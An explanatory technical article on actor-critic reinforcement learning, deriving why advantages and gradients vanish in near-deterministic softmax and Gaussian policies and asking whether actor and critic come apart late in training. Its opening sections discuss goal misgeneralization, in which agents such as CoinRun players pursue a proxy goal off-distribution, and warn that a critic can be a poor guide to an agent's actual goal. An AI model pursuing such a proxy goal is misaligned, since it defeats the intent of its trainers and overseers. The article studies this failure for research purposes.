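# Vanishing advantages in near-deterministic policies, and how actor and critic come apart late in training

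## The actor, the critic and the late-training question

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the correct action. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions. The critic, or value function, predicts how much reward the actor will go on to collect, and the algorithm uses that prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In deep reinforcement learning both functions are neural networks, and engineers have applied deep actor-critic methods to simulated robots, video games and language models.

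Late in training, many actors become near-deterministic, putting almost all their probability on one action in most of the states they visit. The advantages that train the actor then tend to shrink, because they measure how an action compares with the actor's usual behaviour, and the actor rarely departs from it. The critic learns from its own error in predicting reward, which need not shrink at the same time. One conjecture is that the actor therefore keeps whatever internal features predicted reward early in training while the critic goes on refining its own, and that the two then disagree in unfamiliar situations. No published study appears to have tested all of these steps in one set of agents, so each has to be considered separately.

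### Values, advantages and a seven-cell corridor

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines the standard terms. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state (a description of its current situation), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually discounted so that a reward arriving *k* steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1.

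A policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action *a* in each state *s*. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its current policy. That makes it an on-policy value, mistakes included, so a critic that learns from a clumsy policy learns what a clumsy policy earns. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* once and following the policy afterwards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the advantage as the difference between the two,

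A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and read it as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. Since V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, the advantages in any state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to exactly zero.

When the action set is small and discrete, the actor usually ends in a softmax. The network produces a score z_a, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities: π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). With two actions, a gap of 4.6 between the logits gives the favoured action a probability of 0.99. Widening the gap brings the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Entropy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the probabilities are. For two actions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

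A toy example gives these quantities numbers. Take a corridor of seven cells. The agent starts in the middle, in cell 4, and can step left or right. In training a coin always lies in cell 7, against the right-hand wall. Taking the coin pays 1 and ends the episode, nothing else pays, and after 100 moves without the coin the episode ends anyway. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin collects it on the third move, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose that the actor already goes right in every cell except the starting one, where it is still making up its mind:

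| Probability of going right in cell 4 | Entropy | Value of cell 4 | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.79 | +0.017 | −0.151 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.81 | +0.0016 | −0.154 |

Going right is as good an action in the bottom row as in the top one. Its advantage is about eighty times smaller only because the cell's value has risen close to the value of going right, an effect called the vanishing advantage. The advantage of going left does not vanish, and even grows a little, but by the bottom row the agent goes left only once in a hundred visits. How much those rare moves still affect the actor depends on the policy gradient, the formula that converts advantages into changes to the actor's weights.

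In the corridor, "go right", "reach the wall" and "reach the coin" are different goals that earn identical reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to similar optimal behaviour in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some novel ones. The three goals lead to different behaviour only off-distribution, in situations that differ systematically from those of training. If the coin is moved to cell 1, an agent that pursues the coin turns left, while an agent with either of the other goals walks away from it. If the coin is removed and a doorway is opened in the right-hand wall, an agent that goes right walks through, while an agent that seeks the wall stops there.

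The layout is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts competently off-distribution but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. If the agent merely gets stuck or flails, they call this a capability failure.

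### One cycle of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the actor-critic algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used and that a large share of later work also uses. PPO repeats one cycle until training ends.

1. **Collect experience.** Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record states, actions and rewards.
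2. **Estimate advantages.** Nobody knows the true advantages, so the algorithm builds estimates from the critic. The basic ingredient is the one-step surprise δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s): the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*, minus the value the critic had predicted for the current one. Generalized advantage estimation, the method of the 2015 paper, adds up these surprises over the following steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step. At λ = 0 the estimate is a single surprise. At λ = 1 it is the whole observed return minus the critic's prediction, which is noisier but does not depend on the critic being right.
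3. **Update the actor.** Gradient steps raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of actions with negative advantage. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band around 1. In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, a band of 0.8 to 1.2 scored best.
4. **Fit the critic.** Gradient steps reduce the squared error between the critic's prediction for each state and a target computed from the observed rewards, usually the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier prediction.

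The algorithm updates the actor and critic together, over several passes through the same batch. It then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Both networks therefore train only on states that the current actor visits, though they may retain some of what they learned from earlier batches.

Suppose the actor in the corridor goes right everywhere and the critic has learned the exact values of 0.81 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 5 and 1 for cell 6. The surprise on the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the other two moves also give zero, so these estimates don't change the actor. If the critic is slightly off, the estimates are no longer zero, but they reflect the critic's error and not how good it is to go right. PPO's limit on the ratio plays no part in this, because the probability of an action that is already at 0.99 can grow by only about 1 per cent, which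 is well within the limit.

Design choices affect how far this stalling goes. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which enlarges small advantages even when they are only noise. Many also add an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the actor for spreading out its action probabilities. Bista recommends the bonus because a policy can otherwise become nearly deterministic and keep reinforcing its early choices, even where better actions exist. The bonus is optional, and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their robotics experiments.

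The remaining choice is whether the actor and critic share their early layers, with separate outputs on top, or have separate networks. Shared layers compute features, the internal quantities a network derives from its input, for both. Sharing saves computation, but training the critic to reduce its prediction error then also changes the features the actor uses. Bista points out that the features the actor needs for choosing actions only partly overlap with those the critic needs for predicting returns.

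### The conjecture in four steps

With these parts in place, the conjecture breaks down as follows.

1. **A near-deterministic actor stops getting informative gradients.** This is mostly a matter for mathematics, because the gradient of a softmax policy has an exact expression. Training logs from language models add evidence on whether the effect appears at scale.
2. **The critic goes on learning.** Measurements inside networks bear on this: how the critic's error, weights and features change after the actor has settled, and whether it keeps its plasticity, the ability to learn new targets.
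3. **The actor's features therefore stay those it learned early.** Measurements help here too, but the most direct evidence comes from training-order experiments, which reward one goal first and another later and then look at which one the agent retains. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest of these, with over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 off-distribution environments for each.
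4. **Actor and critic disagree off-distribution.** Only tests outside the training distribution can show this, by comparing what the agent does with what its critic predicts. Langosco and colleagues found such a disagreement in CoinRun.

Evidence that the actor has stalled does not show that the critic is still learning, because the critic may well have stalled too. In the corridor, an actor that always goes right visits three cells before it takes the coin, so the critic has only three values to learn, and once it has learned them its error is zero. The critic can keep learning only if something in the environment remains unpredicted, such as random events, a wide variety of levels or rare situations.

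Rare situations can separate the goals. If the coin is in cell 1 in one training episode out of a hundred, a policy that always goes right loses only about 1 per cent of its return. This fits the account in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, in which a proxy survives ordinary training because pursuing it is approximately optimal when the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. When the coin is in cell 1, though, the critic predicts 0.81 and the return is zero, a large error that it can correct if the coin's position is visible. Training on this error can lead the critic to represent the coin, while the actor may not, because it hardly ever samples a left turn. But the critic learns to predict zero when the coin is on the left, because that is what this actor earns there. It can therefore become sensitive to the coin by learning where the actor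 fails, without learning that the coin is worth pursuing.

The actor can also keep changing while the critic learns, because if the two share layers, the critic's updates change the features that the actor uses. Even where those features stay the same, the word "therefore" in step 3 needs its own evidence. An actor that goes right earns every reward available in the training corridor, so its features might persist because the data gives no reason to change them, whatever the size of the gradients. To show that vanishing advantages cause the persistence, an experiment would have to restore the actor's learning signal, for instance by raising the entropy late in training, and test whether the features then change.

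Frozen features could also leave actor and critic in full agreement. Both might settle early on "reach the wall", and the critic might then only improve its estimates of the distance to the wall, while still ranking situations in the same order as the actor. Disagreement can also arise without any of the earlier steps. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch in CoinRun to different inductive biases, meaning that actor and critic tend towards different solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. Such a difference could be present from early in training, and a test on a finished agent cannot distinguish it from a gap that opened late.

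### Reading a critic to learn an agent's goal

The question matters in practice because a critic is easy to inspect. It assigns a single number to every state, so a researcher can change one detail of a state and see whether the number rises or falls. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applies this method to an agent trained only on reward. Its critic had come to reflect the rules for when the agent can collect a diamond, and the effect of food and water on the agent's health. A researcher may be tempted to go further and treat the critic's high numbers as the agent's goals.

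But a PPO agent needs its critic only during training, and after deployment the actor alone chooses what to do. A researcher who moves the coin in the corridor and watches the critic's output learns what the critic responds to, but the agent may walk to the right regardless. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

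Under the conjecture, if all four steps hold, the gap between the actor and the critic widens as training goes on. A critic from late in training would then be the worst guide to its actor, even though it has the most detail to read. If the gap comes from inductive biases alone, critics from early in training would be just as suspect, and training for less time would not help.

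## The policy gradient of a near-deterministic softmax policy

The exact formula for the softmax policy gradient lets us check most of the conjecture's first step, that a near-deterministic actor stops getting informative gradients.

### Deriving the gradient

The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has its own logit z(s, a) for every action in every state, so that changing one logit affects the choice in one state only. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state *s*. The policy gradient theorem relates a small change in the policy to the change in expected return V:

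change in V = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a Q(s, a) · (change in π(a|s)).

Raising the logit of action *a* by a small amount raises that action's own probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and lowers the probability of every other action *b* at the rate π(a)π(b). Putting these rates into the inner sum gives π(a)Q(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b)Q(b). The sum over *b* is just the value of the state, so the expression shrinks to π(a) times the advantage of *a*:

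∂V/∂z(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the lemma that the policy gradient with respect to a logit is the product of how often the agent visits the state, how often it takes the action there, and how much better than average the action is.

In a near-deterministic policy, this product is small for every action. As in the corridor, the favoured action's advantage has vanished, and the alternative still has a large negative advantage but a probability close to zero.

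Suppose a state has two actions, and the reward for the better one is D higher. Let *p* be the probability that the policy chooses the better action. The average reward is then pD above the worse action's reward, so the better action has an advantage of (1−p)D and the worse one has −pD. The gradient on each action's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is p(1−p)D for the better action and −p(1−p)D for the worse.

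| *p* | Advantage of favoured action | Advantage of alternative | Gradient on favoured logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 D | −0.5 D | 0.25 D |
| 0.9 | 0.1 D | −0.9 D | 0.09 D |
| 0.99 | 0.01 D | −0.99 D | 0.0099 D |
| 0.999 | 0.001 D | −0.999 D | 0.000999 D |

Between the top and bottom rows, the gradient falls by a factor of 250, although the difference between the two actions stays the same. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) remark in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero. This applies to bad policies as well as good ones. If *p* were the probability of the worse action, the gradient would have the same size and the opposite sign, so a small gradient doesn't show that the policy has found the right action.

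This formula applies only to softmax policies, and the Gaussian policies common in robotics have a different one. Normalising the advantages changes the size of the steps.

### What a batch of samples contains

The exact gradient is an average over all actions, but a learning algorithm estimates it from a batch of sampled ones. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives how far a single sample moves the logits. Sampling an action with probability P and advantage A changes that action's logit by η(1−P)A, where η is the learning rate, and the logit of every other action *o* by −ηP_oA. These changes sum to zero, and they are small when P is close to 1.

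With p = 0.999 in the two-action example, a sample of the favoured action changes its logit by (1−p)²D, a millionth of D, before scaling by the learning rate. A sample of the alternative changes the logits by p²D, which is nearly D. The policy samples the alternative only about once in a thousand times, but those samples contribute 99.9 per cent of the average gradient.

At p = 0.999, the chance that 256 samples from this state never include the alternative action is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77 per cent. At p = 0.99 it is about 8 per cent. Most batches collected at p = 0.999 therefore give almost no information about which action is better, and the occasional batch with one rare action produces a large, noisy correction.

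A baseline such as the critic's prediction does not change the average gradient, but it does affect which samples carry it. Suppose the two rewards suddenly swap, so that the favoured action now pays nothing and the alternative pays D. Until the critic notices, it still predicts about pD, so every sample of the favoured action comes out about D worse than expected and pushes its logit down a little. Once the critic has learned the new, lower value, the favoured action looks about average again. The actor's correction then rests almost entirely on rare samples of the alternative. A critic that learns quickly after such a change thus removes the common, weak evidence that the actor's habit has stopped paying and leaves only the rare, strong evidence. (The average is unaffected, so in a large enough batch this makes no difference.)

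### How quickly the policy approaches certainty

Because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves, the last part of the improvement is slow. Let *x* be the gap between the two logits, ln(p/(1−p)). Both logits move at the rate p(1−p)D in opposite directions, so *x* grows at the rate 2p(1−p)D. Solving this equation from even odds gives the time needed to reach a gap of *x*:

t = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ + 2x) / (2D).

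Time *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of exact gradient steps. When *x* is large, the exponential dominates, so eˣ is about 2Dt, the probability of the worse action is about 1/(2Dt), and the reward shortfall is about 1/(2t). Each halving of the shortfall therefore takes about twice as long as the one before.

Mei and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For a single state with K actions and a uniform starting policy, the shortfall after *t* steps is at most 5K²/t, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.4. For other starting policies the bound becomes 1/(c²t), where *c* is the lowest probability of the best action during training. If *c* is 0.01, this bound is 10,000/t, which is uninformative for the first 10,000 steps because the shortfall can't exceed 1. They also proved a lower bound proportional to 1/t, so the plain softmax gradient can't converge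 at a faster rate.

One of their examples shows why the starting probabilities matter so much. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94 per cent of its probability on the worst. If the best action starts at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy gets close to the best action within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps. At the start of the slow run, both good actions have large advantages, but the second-best is five times as likely, so by the formula its logit grows more than four times as fast. The policy becomes nearly certain of the second-best action, and the best action's logit then grows slowly because its remaining advantage is small and its probability is tiny. This is a very simple case of an early preference that persists after a better option is available, and it involves no features.

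The policy does eventually escape, however, if it is a tabular softmax policy trained by exact gradient ascent. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it converges to the best policy as long as every state has some chance of being the starting state and the learning rate is small enough. They gave no rate, but conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Li, Wei and colleagues confirmed this in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) by building an environment with at most three actions per state. Even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, the number of training steps in this environment is at least |S| raised to the power 2^(c/(1−γ)), divided by the learning rate, where |S| is the number of states and *c* is a constant.

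Li and colleagues obtained this result by chaining decisions. Each key state in their chain takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time that the state two places earlier took. Leaving out constants, if one state needs 1,000 steps, the state two places later needs over 30,000, and the state two places after that needs more than 5 million. The chain is a deliberately constructed worst case, so it does not show that ordinary environments behave this way. But it does show that guaranteed convergence does not, in general, make a vanishing gradient harmless.

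### The time needed to unlearn a choice

Late in training, an actor may have to reverse a choice. If the rewards of the two actions swap after the policy has reached a logit gap of *x*, the gap shrinks at the same rate as it grew. Returning to even odds therefore takes as long as reaching *x* from even odds did, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ + 2x)/(2D). This is about 6.6/D from p = 0.9, 54/D from 0.99 and 506/D from 0.999. With D = 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the last of these is about 1,270 exact gradient steps. The policy spends nearly nine-tenths of that time moving from 0.999 to 0.99, so the agent's behaviour would barely change for most of the process and then change fairly suddenly.

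Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved the same symmetry for a family of policies that includes the softmax. After *n* updates towards one action, returning to the starting policy takes at least *n* opposite updates. If the learning rate decays in proportion to 1/√t, it takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1, which is nearly 30,000 for 10,000 initial updates. Updates may also shrink without a learning rate schedule, because each is weighted by how often the policy visits the state, and a policy that settles may stop visiting it.

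They propose a cross-entropy update, which treats the choice of action as a classification problem whose correct label is the action with the highest current critic value. The update moves each logit in proportion to the difference between the label (1 or 0) and the action's probability, so an actor that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong action gets an update of almost full size. With learning rate η, undoing *n* updates takes at most 2 + (1/η)·log(1 + 2ηn) cross-entropy updates. At a learning rate of 1, 10,000 updates can therefore be undone in no more than 12.

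The natural policy gradient is an older alternative. It rescales the gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy, and for a tabular softmax this cancels the factor π(a|s), so that each logit moves in proportion to its advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues showed that it gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, whatever the number of states. In the two-action example the logit gap then shrinks at the constant rate D. The time to return to even odds, with D = 1, is:

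| Starting *p* | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Cross-entropy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The methods would use different learning rates in practice, so the figures are best compared within each column. Each extra nine makes the plain gradient take about ten times as long, but adds only a small constant to the time the other two methods take.

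Li and colleagues describe PPO as based on the natural gradient, and suggest that results of this kind help to explain its practical success. This connection to the natural gradient gives PPO only limited protection here. On a fresh batch the ratio of new to old probabilities is exactly 1, so PPO's first step on the actor is an ordinary policy gradient step. Samples of the favoured action still have almost no effect, and a batch without the alternative action still contains no information about how good that action is.

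Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that the cross-entropy update can lower the value of the policy, because it may shift probability among the inferior actions in the wrong direction. They fixed this with a version that penalises all inferior actions equally, and proved that it converges at a rate of 1/t if the best policy is unique. Both versions ignore how much the actions differ in value, so a small critic error that changes the ranking has the same effect as a large true difference. In randomly generated environments with 100 states and noisy transitions, the cross-entropy updates performed worst of the five methods compared, unless the actor also trained on many states that a separate exploring policy had visited.

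The update also needs a critic that estimates the value of every action. A PPO critic estimates only V(s), which doesn't identify the best action, so even a very accurate critic can't give the actor a label to learn from.

### Chains of decisions and rarely visited states

In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, an actor that has learned to go right needs three left turns in a row to find the coin. If it goes right with probability 0.999 in every cell, that happens about once in a billion episodes. In cell 4 the advantage of going left is less than one millionth, because the policy would almost certainly turn round on the next move. In cell 2 the advantage is almost 1, but the actor reaches that cell only about once in a million episodes. The gradient is therefore tiny at every step of the route, because either the advantage is small or visits are rare, and the factor of π(left) at each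 step makes it smaller still.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes studied an extreme case of this dependence, which they call the domino setting. A sequence of decisions has to flip from one action to the other, and each decision starts receiving the right signal only after the following one has flipped. Policy gradient updates then need at least 2^(|S|−1) steps for |S| decisions, while cross-entropy updates need little more than a number proportional to |S|. The researchers caution that the setting requires enormous rewards and makes the problem look worse than it is.

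Their experiments are a fairer guide. The agent moved through a chain of states, where it could leave immediately for a smaller reward or walk to the end for a larger one. The softmax policy gradient was much slower than the cross-entropy updates to find the long route, and the difference widened as the chain grew. With a third action that ended the episode with no reward, the softmax gradient was very slow even with seven states. These were small tabular problems, and the researchers left neural networks to future work.

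*Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) reaches a similar diagnosis for tasks with a fixed number of decisions, H. If the later decisions are still bad, the gradients for the earlier ones point in bad directions, so training everything at once wastes effort on the early decisions. The paper's bound for training everything at once grows with H⁵ and also depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches. Training the last decision first and working backwards reduces the H⁵ to H³.

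The gradient can also vanish when the policy is far from deterministic. Agarwal and colleagues show that in a long chain with a reward only at the end, if the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient and many higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain. This happens because the agent almost never reaches the reward. A small gradient in an actor's training log could come from a near-deterministic policy or from a reward the agent rarely reaches, and telling the two apart requires logging the policy's entropy too.

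*Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021), published the year before their work on cross-entropy, studies updates that may weight the states in any way, whether or not the current policy visits them. It proves that, when the values are known exactly, these updates reach the optimal policy if and only if, in every state, the learning rate times the weight on that state sums to infinity over training. An actor that trains only on its own visits can violate this condition, because its visits to some states may decrease too quickly.

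The algorithm therefore keeps two policies: Dr Jekyll, which only exploits what the critic has learned, and Mr Hyde, which only explores. One of them controls the agent for each whole episode. The algorithm stores each policy's experience separately and trains the actor on a mixture of the two. In the hard tabular planning tasks, it clearly outperformed the other actor-critic algorithms tested.

A separate explorer would take the corridor agent to cell 2 often enough for the critic to learn about it. But in the off-policy softmax update, each logit's update is still multiplied by π(a|s). If the actor goes left in cell 2 once in a thousand times, its update there is scaled down a thousandfold, however often the explorer visits the cell. Exploration can make d(s) large enough, but fixing the effect of a small π(a|s) requires a different update rule or a limit on how deterministic the policy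 can become.

### Keeping a policy away from certainty

An entropy bonus is the usual way to limit how certain a policy becomes. Mei and colleagues proved that with a bonus of strength τ, the policy approaches its target exponentially fast instead of at the 1/t rate. Because the bonus rewards randomness, that target is a slightly more random policy. In the two-action example, its logit gap is D/τ. With D = 1 and τ = 0.2 the gap is 5, which corresponds to p = 0.993. With τ = 0.01 the gap is 100, which is too large to limit certainty in practice.

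The entropy bonus is better at preventing saturation than at reversing it. When the rewards swap, the logit gap shrinks at the rate 2p(1−p)(D + τx), so the vanishing factor p(1−p) multiplies the bonus as well as the reward difference. The speed that Mei and colleagues derived also falls as the policy saturates, because it contains the probability of the least likely action. At p = 0.999 and τ = 0.01D, the bonus speeds up the escape from saturation by at most 7 per cent. A bonus as strong as the reward difference, τ = D, reduces the time to even odds from 506/D without a bonus to about 77/D, but it would also hold a settled policy down to p = 0.73. An experimenter who raises the entropy bonus late in training to see whether the actor's features start to change would therefore have to check that the entropy had actually risen.

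Agarwal and colleagues used a log barrier, which adds a small multiple of the average log-probability of all the actions to the objective. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the barrier's gradient does not vanish. With two actions and strength λ, the barrier narrows the logit gap at a rate of λ(2p−1), which is close to λ when the policy is nearly deterministic. At p = 0.999, a barrier of λ = 0.01D narrows the gap about five times as fast as the reward widens it. The policy settles at about p = 0.995. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) uses a blunter method, an operator that raises any action probability below a threshold back above it after each gradient step.

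Other researchers have replaced the softmax with the escort transform, which makes each action's probability proportional to a power of the absolute value of its score. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes it as theoretically guaranteed to escape saturation quickly. With a power of 2, the gradient for a rare action shrinks with the square root of its probability, so a probability of 0.001 reduces the gradient about thirtyfold rather than a thousandfold. However, Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that the escort transform still unlearns slowly by their definition, and that training sometimes diverged when a score crossed zero.

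The most recent theoretical work on escape, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026), starts from a trap that needs at least three actions. Take the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 again, with a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.861, so the second-best action has a positive advantage of 0.039. Each logit grows at the action's probability times its advantage, which is 0.037 for the second-best action and only 0.0014 for the best. Even though the gradient is exact, the policy becomes more certain of the wrong action until the worst action is rare enough.

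Mei and Osband's update multiplies each action's term by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the advantage multiplied by how surprising the action is, so it nearly removes actions that are both rare and bad. For the limiting version, which drops every action with a negative advantage, they prove a bound on the escape time, provided that the best action holds a fair share of the remaining probability. The bound grows with the logarithm of the odds against the best action, but it is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the favoured one. The bound is therefore ten times as large when the favoured action has probability 0.999 as when it has probability 0.99, before counting the logarithm.

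With only two actions, the gate gives no benefit. There is no third action to keep the favoured one above average, and dropping the negative terms multiplies the correction by *p*, which weakens it slightly. The new update removes an effect that made saturation worse, but learning is still slow because the policy rarely tries the alternative.

### From separate logits to a neural network

These results on convergence and escape all assume a table of independent logits. In a network, the gradient for each weight is a sum over states and actions of the logit gradient times the sensitivity of that logit to the weight. Small logit gradients therefore shrink the gradients in the feature layers as well as the output layer, unless the sensitivities grow enough to compensate.

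*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a bound for this setting. Each answer to a prompt ends in success, a fallback that earns partial credit, or an error, and the proof assumes that the log-probabilities of these outcomes have gradients no larger than a constant G. If one outcome has probability *p*, the gradient of expected reward on that prompt is at most G(1−p), even when that outcome is an error. The gradient therefore vanishes as the outcome becomes certain, even if the model's wording still varies.

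Mei and Osband tested recovery from saturation in a neural network. The actor saw images of handwritten digits, chose one of ten labels and received a reward of 1 for the right one. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then gave it 10,000 steps of reward learning to recover. Averaged over 100 runs per condition, the final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under the ordinary policy gradient, but stayed flat under the gated update. Since the gated update recovered from the same kind of starting point, the long bad training had not destroyed the network's ability to learn the digits, and the ordinary update was limiting its recovery. But the saturation came from supervised training on a fixed label, not from reward, and the test has no critic network, so it supports only the first step of the conjecture.

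They also show that the ordinary gradient can do better than their update when states share weights. In a two-state example, one parameter controls the probability of the same action in both states, and that action has a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other. The ordinary gradient correctly drives the probability to zero. The limiting version of their update discards the evidence of the large loss and settles at a probability of 1/11.

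A near-deterministic actor can also keep learning through shared weights. A state where the policy gives each of two actions probability 0.5 produces a logit gradient of 0.25D, about 250 times as large as a state where it gives one action probability 0.999, given the same reward difference and number of visits. If the actor is certain in most states but undecided in a few, those few can cause most of the change in the features, including those it uses in all the other states. Vanishing advantages therefore keep an actor's features fixed only if the actor is near-deterministic in almost every state it visits often.

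## Cases where the gradient grows or turns to noise instead

The result that the gradient vanishes as a policy becomes nearly deterministic applies to softmax policies with exact advantages. Robots usually need continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so their actors mostly use Gaussian policies, which behave differently as they become nearly deterministic. In practice, algorithms also use estimated advantages, which contain the critic's errors, and a common step in PPO enlarges those errors as the true advantages disappear.

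### Gaussian policies

The network of a Gaussian policy outputs a mean action μ, and the agent takes the action a = μ + σξ, where ξ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation σ sets how far the agent strays from the mean, so the policy becomes deterministic as σ approaches zero. For an action with one dimension, the log-probability is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant.

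For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², which equals ξ/σ because a − μ = σξ. Each sample changes the mean in proportion to ξ/σ times its estimated advantage, so for the same ξ and advantage, a sample has a hundred times as much effect at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 1.

True advantages, however, shrink roughly in proportion to σ when σ is small, because all the sampled actions lie close to the mean and earn nearly the same reward. This cancels the factor 1/σ. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows that as σ goes to zero, the average gradient tends to the slope of the action value at the mean action, multiplied by the sensitivity of that action to the weights. This limit is finite, and it is zero only where the actor can gain nothing by shifting its mean slightly.

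Suppose that the reward is −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1, and that the current mean is 0.95. The average reward is −(μ − 1)² − σ², and its derivative with respect to μ is 2(1 − μ) = 0.1, whatever σ is. The samples vary around this average, and how much they vary depends on the quality of the advantages:

| σ | Average gradient | Spread of single-sample gradients, exact advantages | Spread with a random error of 0.1 in the advantages |
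|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 100 |

A narrower policy gives less noisy gradients when the advantages are exact, but if they contain an error of fixed size, the spread of the gradient estimates eventually grows as 1/σ. At σ = 0.01, the actor must average about 10,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and at σ = 0.001 it must average a million.

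The average gradient of a Gaussian policy also responds much faster than that of a softmax policy when the best action changes. If the best action moved from 1 to −1, the Gaussian gradient would immediately become −3.9, even at σ = 0.001, whereas a softmax policy at p = 0.999 would hardly move for hundreds of steps. But a narrow Gaussian policy only samples actions near its mean, so if a better action lies beyond a stretch of worse ones, the local slope points the wrong way or is zero.

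In this example any reduction in σ raises the average reward, so an actor that learns σ along with its other weights will keep lowering σ. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) points out that the known convergence results for GPOMDP, a basic policy gradient algorithm, no longer hold under this common practice, because they require a bound on the objective's curvature and that bound grows in proportion to 1/σ².

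### Diverging gradients in PPO

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied how a shrinking σ affects PPO when the policy uses a single σ for all action dimensions. Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the expected length of a batch's gradient. If σ has hardly changed since the agent collected the batch, the bound is proportional to 1/σ and to how sensitive the mean action is to the weights. It also falls with the square root of the batch size, as sampling noise does.

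The theorem depends on two constants. One limits how heavy the tails of the gradient's length can be. The other, κ, is the mean squared length of the PPO gradient divided by that of the log-probability's gradient, so it is roughly the mean squared advantage estimate. The bound diverges as σ falls only if κ does not shrink too fast. If the advantages were exact and shrank in proportion to σ, κ would fall as σ² and the bound would stay flat. Errors in the advantage estimates keep κ from falling this fast, and so does rescaling the estimates to a fixed spread. Grieco and colleagues estimated both constants while training a simulated robot arm, and neither diverged or fell to zero.

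Their second theorem shows that, under similar assumptions, sharpness grows as 1/σ². Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and it measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Plain gradient descent generally becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a learning rate that worked at σ = 1 may be far too large at σ = 0.1. The researchers knew of no efficient way to estimate the theorem's constants, so they could test only its consequences.

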